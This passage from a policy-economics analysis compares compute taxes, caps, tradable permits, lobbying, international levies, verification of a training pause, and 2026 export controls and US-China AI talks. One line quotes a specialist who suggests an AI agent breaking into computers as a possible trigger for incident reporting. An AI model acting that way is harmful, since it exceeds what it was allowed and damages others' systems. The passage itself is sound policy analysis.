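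Competition complicates any policy that treats labs differently. If a lab values performance only for winning the race, giving it a very large subsidy makes disaster extremely unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can spend heavily on safety. But a small subsidy can reduce safety if rivals put less effort into safety to keep up. Exempting one lab from a compute tax could have the same effect.

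Even subsidizing the more careful lab can backfire. If only the race winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more careful lab is better than subsidizing its rival when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When the labs' beliefs differ less, subsidizing the less careful lab may do more good, because that lab is then under less pressure to take risks.

Jensen and colleagues obtained these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, not by mathematical proof. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, and there is much less evidence on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. The model covers a single period, so it leaves out any extra time that slower development would give safety researchers. In a summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that changing compute prices alone does not look especially promising. He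 thinks that tying the price to a lab's behaviour, for example with a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

### Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade system

Bornstein and Bedi designed their permits to encourage efficiency. Each year, a regulator would give a company free allowances equal to

computation used × benchmark energy per FLOP × assistance factor.

The regulator could, for example, adjust the assistance factor to reward clean energy or penalize past violations. Companies that use less energy per FLOP than the benchmark would have allowances left to sell or save. Bornstein and Bedi hope that these sales would help smaller companies compete and that greater efficiency would reduce emissions.

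To show that the system reduces computation, they model a company whose loss from imperfect performance is x^(−k) when it uses x units. If each unit costs p and each permit costs b, the company uses

x = [k/(p + b)]^(1/(k + 1)).

With k = 1 and p = 1, a permit price of 3 cuts a company's computation from 1 unit to 0.5. The number of free allowances does not appear in the formula, so the reduction comes entirely from the permit price, which the model takes as given instead of deriving it from supply and demand. A tax of the same amount per unit would reduce computation equally. In the model, a company with enough free allowances can end up better off, but not every company can be a seller.

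The proposed formula for free allowances would also weaken the cap, because a company that did more computation would receive more allowances. Suppose the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy per unit of computation and a company needs only 0.8. If it does 100 units of computation, it receives 90 allowances, uses 80 and has 10 left to sell. If it later does 200 units and the regulator updates its allocation, it has 20 left to sell. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time, but total computation could still grow.

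Bornstein and Bedi also argue that having only a few powerful AI companies makes advanced AI more worrying, because those companies' goals may conflict with the public's. In Jensen and colleagues' model, however, closely matched competitors may neglect safety. Helping small companies catch up could therefore reduce the concentration of power while making the race more dangerous.

### Whether scarcity has redirected innovation

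Evidence from pollution control supports the idea that regulation affects innovation, but is less informative about which policy encourages it most. According to Storrøsten, the few empirical studies generally find a significant relationship between environmental regulation and research spending. Requate notes that researchers can rarely compare policies under similar economic conditions, and that governments often apply several policies to the same pollutant.

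Frey's *Technology Diffusion and Environmental Regulation* examines which US coal plants installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust, after the government introduced tradable permits. Plants that faced strict state rules and expected low installation costs were likely to install them. This suggests that direct regulation still mattered in a permit market, but the study covers how plants adopted existing equipment, not invention.

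Research on export controls provides more precise estimates. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials listed 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule.

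| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Importers' purchases of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Importers' purchases of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Importers' research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Importers' patent applications | +41.3% |
| Importers' patent applications in controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Chinese suppliers' patent applications in controlled technologies | +361% |

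The suppliers' other patent applications did not rise significantly, which is good evidence that scarcity redirected their research. The 361 percent increase probably started from a low base, since the chance that a supplier applied for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Officials also did not choose the dropped products at random, and patent counts do not measure how useful the inventions were. Other US restrictions on Chinese firms have reduced patenting, mainly by disrupting their work with American inventors.

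Firms that lose access to imports can try to replace them with domestic goods. But a lab under a cap on all compute could not get around the cap by making its own chips, so it might put more effort into efficiency.

The evidence on AI chips is weaker. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules over the next two years. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models using H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek also used a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Bornstein and Bedi cite its models as an example of scarcity encouraging efficiency.

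But labs have other reasons to become more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google, which faced no such controls, cut its emissions per prompt by a factor of more than 30. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese labs' focus on efficiency partly to limited compute and capital and partly to government priorities. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that Chinese companies had trained leading models on unrestricted chips but were still obtaining restricted ones. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that AI benchmark scores rose after successive restrictions. Scores would probably have risen anyway, so the timing does not show that the restrictions caused the gains.

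Despite gains in efficiency, Chinese labs still lack compute, especially for serving large numbers of users, according to the Asia Society. A compute cap could likewise slow labs down even as it encouraged them to develop more efficient methods. If they published those methods, competitors outside the cap could use them too.

None of these studies measured whether scarcity led labs to do more or less safety research. The compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose could help answer this by showing how each lab changed the way it divided its compute when chips became more expensive or a cap took effect. Researchers would also have to test whether the resulting models were safer, since a lab could spend more on safety and its models could still become more dangerous.

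## Scarcity rents, incumbents and lobbying

When a cap makes compute scarce, labs can look for methods that use less of it, but they can also lobby the government for a larger share of the permits. In the earlier example with steep damage, the firm's marginal private benefit was 24 − 2q, in millions of dollars, and the regulator could hold the firm to two units with either a cap or a tax of $20 million per unit. Under the cap, the two permits have a combined scarcity rent of $40 million, which is the value they have because the total is limited.

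| Policy | Units of compute | Firms keep ($ million) | Government receives ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12 | 144 | 0 |
| Cap of two, with free permits | 2 | 44 | 0 |
| Cap of two with an auction, or a tax of $20 million | 2 | 4 | 40 |

The last two policies allow the same amount of compute and result in the same expected harm, but firms would be willing to spend up to $40 million on lobbying to get the permits for free.

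### Why established firms may prefer a limit

In 1975, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that governments often limit pollution rather than tax it because the regulated firms prefer limits and have the political influence to get them. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, explain that a limit can even make firms better off than no regulation, because it reduces output and raises prices.

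Suppose AI companies can supply a unit of service for $40, and customers will pay 100 − Q dollars per unit when the industry sells Q million units. Competing companies sell 60 million units at $40 and make no profit. If a rule limits them to 50 million units, the price rises to $50 and they earn $500 million. A tax of $10 per unit leads to the same price and sales, but the government gets the $500 million. Companies would have a reason to defend the limit, since loosening it to 55 million units would cut their profits to $275 million.

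Such profits attract newcomers and last only if something keeps the newcomers out. Free permits help established firms keep them out, because newcomers have to buy what established firms received for nothing. When the US government made take-off and landing slots tradable at four busy airports in 1986, the large airlines that already held most of the slots wanted to keep them. Smaller airlines that hoped to expand wanted the government to auction many of the slots or distribute them by lottery.

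Examples like this are suggestive, but Keohane and colleagues found no conclusive tests of the theory. One study found that limits on cotton dust raised cotton producers' share prices, but a more comprehensive study found the opposite. Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found an error in Buchanan and Tullock's analysis of a two-person case. A government that chooses a limit has not necessarily given in to industry, either. Yohe, in a comment also titled *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, points out that Weitzman and others had already shown that economists' general preference for taxes was not entirely justified.

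### Windfalls in the European carbon market

The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005, and until 2012 governments gave away almost all the permits. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) reports that emissions in the first year were about 4 percent below the number of permits. Some of that gap may have come from firms cutting emissions, but the surplus surprised traders. IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) reports that the permit price fell from €30 per ton on April 24, 2006 to €11.50 on May 2.

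Electricity companies raised their prices even though their permits were free. A company that burns coal uses up permits it could have sold, so it generates electricity only if the electricity price covers the permits' value. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch companies passed on 60 to 100 percent of the permit price. In their model of four countries, free permits gave power companies windfall profits of €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion at a permit price of €20.

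They also cite an estimate that the market raised British power companies' profits by £800 million a year. Those companies received free permits for 134 million of the 157 million tons they emitted, but as a group they would have broken even with free permits for 45 million. The government could therefore have auctioned about two thirds of the free permits without making the industry worse off.

Since 2013, most power companies have had to buy their permits. Other industries still receive many for free, and the European Court of Auditors found in *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) that free permits still made up more than 40 percent of the total. Officials give them to industries that might otherwise move production abroad, but EUbusiness reports that the industries listed as at risk of doing so account for over 90 percent of the EU's industrial emissions. According to the European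 Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*, the market has raised more than €270 billion since 2013, while industry has received free permits worth about €255 billion.

In *Future of carbon pricing* (2026), the industry group ERT asked the EU to keep some free permits until well after 2034, when they were due to end. The Commission later proposed moving the end date to 2038, but it would require companies to invest the permits' value in cutting emissions. Lobbying may have influenced the proposal, but the Commission also had its own concerns about competitiveness.

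AI labs could make a similar argument for free compute permits by warning that the most advanced work would otherwise move abroad. They could then charge customers for the free permits, as the power companies did.

The method of giving out free permits can also increase risk before a cap begins. If labs expect permits in proportion to their past compute, they have a reason to use more compute now. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, study this incentive for natural resources such as fish and water. If each extra unit of compute this year earns the firm in the first table a tenth of a $20 million permit, the firm will use 13 units instead of 12. An auction would avoid this problem, as would basing the permits on compute used before anyone expected a cap.

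### When only a few firms trade

A large firm can also manipulate the permit price, as Hahn (1982) showed in *Market power and transferable property rights*. Suppose a leading lab and a group of small labs share ten permits. The leader and the group each have a marginal private benefit of 100 − 10q, in millions of dollars. The small labs take the permit price as given, but the leader knows its own trades affect the price.

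| Free permits given to the leader | Leader's compute | Small labs' compute | Permit price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 40 |

If the leader starts with eight permits, it sells only two, because selling a third would lower the price of all three. If it starts with two, it buys fewer than it should in order to keep the price down. Either way, its market power reduces the labs' combined benefits by $10 million compared with an equal split. Total compute is still ten units, so the cap holds.

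Training frontier models could be a worse case, because there may be no small buyers and sellers at all. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, finds that economists' models of markets with only a few large firms do not give definite predictions. The labs are also racing one another. A lab that values a permit at $40 million would normally sell it for $60 million, but it would refuse if helping a rival reduced its own expected prizes by more than $20 million. It might even buy permits it did not need, which would reduce total compute but help the lab keep its lead.

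*Permit markets with political and market distortions* (Dickson and MacKenzie, 2020) models two large firms that lobby for free permits and then trade them. Lobbying makes the market less efficient if both firms sell permits, but more efficient if at least one buys. Dickson and MacKenzie consider auctions less open to this kind of lobbying, although firms may then lobby for a share of the revenue. In the EU, for example, the Commission now proposes to return more of its carbon revenue to the industries that pay it, partly through a €100 billion investment bank.

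### Exempting small developers and blocking new rivals

Whether AI regulation would protect large companies from start-ups, as critics often object, depends on which developers it covers. The framework behind Anthropic's proposed federal bill would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up below those limits would avoid costs that Anthropic would have to pay.

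The same rule could still discourage a company from trying to reach the frontier. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.04 percent at one with $50 billion. The rule would probably not keep out a serious competitor, though, because $20 million is small compared with $1 billion in research spending.

A cap with free permits for existing labs would be a much larger barrier, because a newcomer would have to buy permits from the companies it hoped to overtake. A fixed number of licences could keep the newcomer out entirely. A regulator could reduce this problem by auctioning permits regularly and limiting the share that any one lab could hold.

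### What developers asked for in 2026

Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo outside reviews. The requirements Baker Botts describes do not include a tax or a cap on compute. The bill would override some state laws on AI risk. Under it, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed certain kinds of severe, near-term danger.

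Anthropic's draft AI bill leaked in October, and the backlash put the company on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, nevertheless asked Congress again to regulate all frontier AI companies (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

In September, OpenAI was instead the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). It has also endorsed a plan to require outside safety reviews, according to *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News). On November 30, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately called for stricter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI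 Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026).

A cynic would say that both companies are asking for rules that would cost them little, since they already test their models and publish safety plans. The same rules might burden competitors that do less. One national law would also be simpler for them than many state laws, and neither company is asking to pay a tax on the danger it creates.

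But both companies have held back products at their own expense, and Anthropic's proposed size limits would exempt its smaller rivals. Someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe might well ask for testing and outside reviews before a tax, because regulators know too little to set a good one.

Self-interest and concern about risk can also lead a company to make the same request. In Gan's model of three racing labs, each lab would gain from a rule that slowed all three, but would lose by slowing down alone. The public would be safer too, although customers would wait longer for better AI. A company's support for a rule would reveal more about its motives if the rule cost it more than its rivals, as an auction might if the company had expected to get its permits for free.

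### Would fewer labs be safer?

If racing causes much of the danger, keeping new labs out might reduce it. In the earlier contest for a $1,000 million prize, with compute at $40 million per unit, five labs together use 20 units. Two labs together use 12.5, and a single lab has nobody to race. A single lab would also take into account the industry's whole loss from a catastrophe, rather than only a share of it.

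It would still ignore most of the harm to everyone else, and it might take greater risks in other ways. If five labs have two units of compute each, none can train a model with more than two. If one lab has all ten, it can put them into a single run, which could be more dangerous if the risk comes from the largest model. Racing would also continue if there were a strong lab in another country.

The lab that remained would have great power over its customers and the government. A regulator often depends on the firms it oversees for information and trained staff, and may come to serve their interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. With several labs, officials can compare one lab's safety claims with another's, and they can shut down one system while people keep using the others. If hospitals and the military relied on a single lab, few officials would be willing to suspend its licence.

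For these reasons, reducing the number of labs seems a poor way to slow a race. Limiting the size of training runs or the pace of development would address the race more directly and leave the regulator less dependent on any one company.

### How far lobbying can weaken each instrument

Firms can lobby for a lower tax rate, a looser cap or easier licence conditions. Europe's experience with pollution shows that both taxes and caps are vulnerable to lobbying. Keohane and colleagues note that European environmental taxes were typically too low to make firms cut pollution, and that the carbon market began with too many permits.

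The damage from a concession depends partly on how strongly firms respond to price. The table uses two earlier examples to compare a tax that is 20 percent too low with a cap that is 20 percent too high.

| Example | Intended compute | With the lower tax | With the looser cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal benefit of 24 − 2q, tax of $20 million | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Marginal benefit of 100 − 10q, tax of $40 million | 6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

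In the first example, a one percent fall in the tax raises compute by five percent, so weakening the tax is much worse than weakening the cap. In the second, the same fall raises compute by only two thirds of a percent, so weakening the cap is somewhat worse. Nobody knows which example better matches AI.

One political advantage of a cap is that the government can give firms free permits without allowing more compute. Free permits might persuade labs to accept a strict cap, at the public's expense. As the British estimate shows, the government may need to give away only some of the permits. A tax can do the same if it exempts a fixed amount of compute for each firm, but exempting a whole type of compute would let that type grow without limit.

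Lobbying to weaken a licence is the hardest to detect. A lower tax rate or a higher cap is easy to see, but a licensing authority can lower its standards by accepting an easier test or a weaker safety case. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model only if the danger was foreseeable and near, and threatened to cost more than $1 billion or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Raising those figures would attract attention, but few people outside the industry would notice a narrower reading of "foreseeable", which could weaken the rule just as much.

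## Common levies and global caps between countries

A lab that cannot weaken its own government's rules may be able to train its models in another country. A government may also hesitate to restrain its labs if a foreign rival would then overtake them. An agreement between countries would reduce both problems, and it could fix either a price or quantities.

### The case for negotiating one price

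In climate talks, countries have usually bargained over how much each may emit, and each wants a large quota for itself and small ones for everyone else. Weitzman (2014), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help*, proposed that countries instead negotiate a single minimum carbon price, with each keeping the revenue it collects. The economist William Nordhaus has long argued for harmonized carbon taxes.

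Suppose ten identical countries each have a marginal private benefit from compute of 100 − 10q, in millions of dollars, where q is the number of units the country uses. Each unit does $40 million of expected harm wherever it is used, divided equally among the ten. A country acting alone would charge its labs only for the $4 million of harm it suffers, and they would use 9.6 units. But if it voted on a price that all ten had to charge, it would choose $40 million. A higher price reduces its own labs' use of compute, but also reduces the harm it suffers from compute used in the other nine countries. Weitzman calls this a "countervailing force" against self-interest.

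Quotas do not have this effect when countries negotiate them separately. If the ten countries agreed on a total of 60 units, the permits would be worth $2.4 billion, and any change in how they were divided would make one country richer at another's expense. Under the levy, each country would keep its own $240 million in revenue. Countries could also negotiate a single percentage by which they would all cut compute, but those with fast-growing AI industries would object to a limit based on past use.

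*A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* would let each country meet a common minimum price with a tax, tradable permits or a mix of the two, provided that the resulting price is observable.

The argument is weaker when countries disagree about the harm. Weitzman finds that a population-weighted majority vote comes close to the best price only if the median benefit per person from reducing emissions is close to the average. Suppose six of the ten countries each expect a unit of compute to do them $2 million of harm, and the other four each expect $7 million. The total harm per unit is still $40 million, but the majority would vote for a price of $20 million.

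AI also differs from carbon because most of the leading labs are in the United States and China. Other countries could vote for a high price at little cost to their own industries, but the United States and China would be unlikely to accept it. If those two negotiated alone and counted only harm to their own people, who are about a fifth of the world's population, the best price for them jointly would be only about a fifth of the full harm.

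### Subsidies and totals

A government can collect the levy and then give the money back to its labs. If it returns $30 million of the $40 million per unit through cheap electricity or subsidized chips, they will use nine units instead of six. Letting each country keep its revenue makes a common price easier to negotiate, but it also gives every government the money to offset the tax. A state laboratory might not respond to the levy at all if the government raised its budget to cover the bill.

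A common price, like any tax, leaves total compute use uncertain. If compute turns out to be worth $30 million more per unit in all ten countries, total use rises from 60 units to 90.

### What each country would choose by itself

Without an agreement on which instrument to use, each country would choose its own. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Mideksa and Weitzman, 2019) studies countries whose pollution harms one another. If uncertainty in each country is independent of uncertainty in the others, a country's best choice still follows the relative-slopes rule, applied to its own marginal private benefit and the marginal damage it suffers itself.

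This result predicts what self-interested countries will choose, which may not be best for the world. In the earlier steep-damage case, where c was 2 and d was 10, a tax did $4 million worse than a cap. If ten countries share that damage equally, each faces a slope of only 1 and finds a tax $500,000 better for itself, although the tax still leaves the world $4 million worse off than a cap would.

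Independence matters because a country's extra compute does more harm if other countries are also using more than expected. Suppose another country has no cap, its compute responds k times as strongly to surprises as the home country's, and the correlation between the two countries' surprises is ρ. If dᵢ is the slope of the home country's own damage, the advantage of a tax becomes

Δ = σ²[c − (1 + 2kρ)dᵢ]/(2c²).

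With c = 2, σ² = 4 and dᵢ = 0.8, the tax does $600,000 better if the surprises are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, the cap does $200,000 better when the countries respond equally and $1 million better when the other country's response is twice as large. Berreby and colleagues find the same tendency in a carbon model with shared technology shocks, where a cap becomes more attractive to one economy as the size of the other, which has no climate policy, increases.

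Independence seems unlikely for AI because methods spread across borders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's knowledge. That share comes from fitting the model to a scenario, not from measurements. Some surprises are local, such as a power shortage, but a better training method would probably make compute more valuable in both countries. A breakthrough in one country may also increase the other's fear of falling behind, and so its demand for compute.

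### When one country can cause the harm alone

If nine of ten countries cut their carbon emissions, they achieve about nine tenths of what all ten would. The same is true of AI if each unit of compute adds the same danger. But if the danger comes only from the world's largest training run and the tenth country carries it out, restraint by the other nine does not reduce the danger.

In an intermediate case, each country's AI programme could independently cause a catastrophe. Suppose an unregulated programme has a 10 percent chance of doing so and a regulated one has a 1 percent chance. With ten unregulated programmes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65 percent. It falls to 18 percent if nine countries regulate and to 10 percent if all ten do. An agreement without the tenth country is still very useful, but that country accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

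A levy can also leave a large chance that some lab crosses a dangerous threshold, even if each lab is unlikely to. Suppose the levy is high enough that each of ten labs has only a 5 percent chance of finding it worthwhile to cross. If the surprises that make crossing worthwhile are independent across labs, the chance that at least one lab crosses is about 40 percent. If the same surprise affects all ten, the chance is 5 percent, but they all cross together. A limit on the size of each training run would stop every lab that obeyed it, provided the limit was below the threshold. A cap on the world's total compute would not, because one lab could buy enough permits to cross.

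### Staying outside and moving abroad

A country that stays outside the agreement can attract labs from countries that join. In the earlier example, a lab in a participating country uses six units and keeps $180 million after paying the levy. In a country with no rule, it would use ten units and keep $500 million, so it would leave if moving cost less than $320 million. If its government capped it at six units and gave it free permits, the lab would keep $420 million and gain only $80 million by moving. If the government auctioned the permits, the lab would have as much reason to leave as under the levy. A government could reduce that incentive by returning the revenue as a fixed grant to labs that stay.

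AI labs can move abroad to avoid a levy or cap more easily than companies in most industries, because they can train a model in another country and send the weights home over the internet. Participating countries could charge the levy when a company sells a model to their citizens, wherever it was trained, or ban the sale of models above the size limit. Neither measure would restrain a military project or a lab that used its model only for its own research.

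If chip factories are already producing all they can, any chips that participating countries do not buy will go to the country outside the agreement, whether the agreement sets a levy or a cap on the use of compute. A levy or cap on chip production would avoid this, as long as the outside country could not make its own chips.

The two instruments differ more clearly in how they affect the incentive to race. The table uses the earlier contest for a $1,000 million prize, now with one lab in a participating country and one outside. Compute costs $40 million per unit, and the levy adds another $40 million.

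| Rule | Home lab's compute | Outside lab's compute | Home lab's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.3 | 50% |
| Levy in both countries | 3.1 | 3.1 | 50% |
| Levy at home only | 2.8 | 5.6 | 33% |
| Levy at home only, and the prize doubles | 5.6 | 11.1 | 33% |
| Cap of 2.8 at home only, and the prize doubles | 2.8 | 9.0 | 24% |

When the prize doubles, the cap keeps total compute much lower than the levy does, but the home lab's chance of winning falls. A government would therefore face more pressure to abandon the cap just when it was preventing the largest increase in compute.

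Rules that reduce risk at home can increase it worldwide. Gan compares several rules that the leading country might adopt while the follower develops AI at full speed. The first column gives the results if the danger ends everywhere once one country has AI that surpasses human experts in every field, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other's systems. The second gives the results if the danger continues until both countries have such AI.

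| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if both countries continue |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| AI research uses older models | 87% | 97% |
| 5 percent of compute for capability research, 25 percent for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The risk ceiling does badly because it slows the leader late in development, which lets the follower catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous. If both countries pause for 24 months and continue their safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7 percent in the first case but only to 79 percent in the second. These figures rest on the earlier scenario's assumption that one country at full speed creates a 75 percent risk. They are better evidence that a foreign rival can change which rule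 is best than of the size of the risk.

### What inspectors would have to check

To enforce either a levy or a cap on compute, inspectors need to know how much compute each country uses. For a levy, they also have to check the payments.

| | Common levy | Cap on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Chips and how much labs use them | Chips, data centres and the size of training runs |
| Financial evidence | Tax paid, and subsidies that offset it | None needed for the limit itself |
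| State laboratories | Whether the levy affects their decisions | Whether they stay within the limit |
| Earliest sign of a breach | Often the accounts, after labs have used the compute | Unexplained chips or an oversized run, possibly while it is under way |

A levy on each sale by chipmakers would be simpler to collect because there are so few chipmakers. Inspectors would still have to look for subsidies, and a country that made its own chips could sell them to its labs cheaply.

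In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project scenario with permits for new chips, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause the most advanced development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. As Gan describes the verification, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and labs train models only in audited facilities. The labs must also make their research transparent.

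Gan asks when such a pause would be worth keeping. In an illustrative game, a country gets 2.5 if both countries pause and 1.0 if they race. It gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond, in which case the other gets 0.6. Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m per month. If they do so within the w months that the other country has to respond, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Obeying the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating if

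2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)),

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.38. This means a 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the gap between the countries' best models has not changed.

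| Months into the pause | Months the leader has to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

By this calculation, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. The date is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change | Last month the agreement is worthwhile |
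|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But whatever the values, the response time shrinks because a pause in training that lets countries keep adding chips makes cheating steadily easier. In the model, the response time would stay constant if the agreement also froze the number of chips and their performance. The permits for new chips in *Plan A* would slow the decline in response time, and its five-year pause would probably need that. A levy would slow the decline only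 if it was high enough to discourage both countries from buying chips.

Carrying out a response takes up part of the response time. Miotti proposes that an international body run regular drills to measure how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Similar drills could measure how quickly a country could restart its own programme.

The threat to restart the race must also be believable. If a race is very likely to end in catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to let its rival win. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones from the scenario, no amount of monitoring deters cheating for the first 6.1 months. After that, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 10.4. Gan's monitoring costs also leave out the risk that inspections might reveal sensitive information,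 such as military secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider this risk a major reason that arms control is rare.

### Export controls as a limit on other countries

US restrictions on chip exports to China already limit another country's access to compute, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips outside China. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, issued a rule to restrict this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know doing so will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.

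That amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By Aguirre's rough estimate of their speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The rule adds together data centres that share work, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a run among them. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to a restricted company.

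The rule shows how much a country may have to do to prevent relocation. Suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. The United States now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that report their shipments. It may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Nordhaus has proposed a similar penalty for climate policy, in which countries that charge a common carbon price put tariffs on goods from those that don't.

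The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it clearer authority.

Export controls limit a rival's compute but do not restrain American labs. They reduce the danger from those labs only if the United States uses its longer lead to slow down. In Gan's scenario, a follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends this to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader extends it to 14.9 months. Protecting research secrets may therefore help more than restricting chips.

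Export controls would have an uncertain effect on a future agreement. They would give the leader longer to respond to cheating, but they might also give the follower less reason to cooperate. Gan's agreement would last 10.8 months instead of 18.9 if the leader could expect 55 percent, rather than half, of the control that the two countries would divide in a race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) also reports that President Trump said China will make its own chips if the United States does not sell them. Any limit that relied on controlling chip exports would then be weaker.

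### The US-China talks

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence". The announced terms include no tax or limit on compute.

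Even the planned US-China incident channel will require domestic rules. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

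Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help with an agreement based on capability or risk, but would not show how many chips either country had.

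Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new export rule took effect. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would begin, so they could be anything from shared safety tests to a limit on compute. Trump also said he would not allow US companies to build data centres abroad. Enforcing that would make it harder for American labs to avoid a domestic tax or cap by moving their training to another country.
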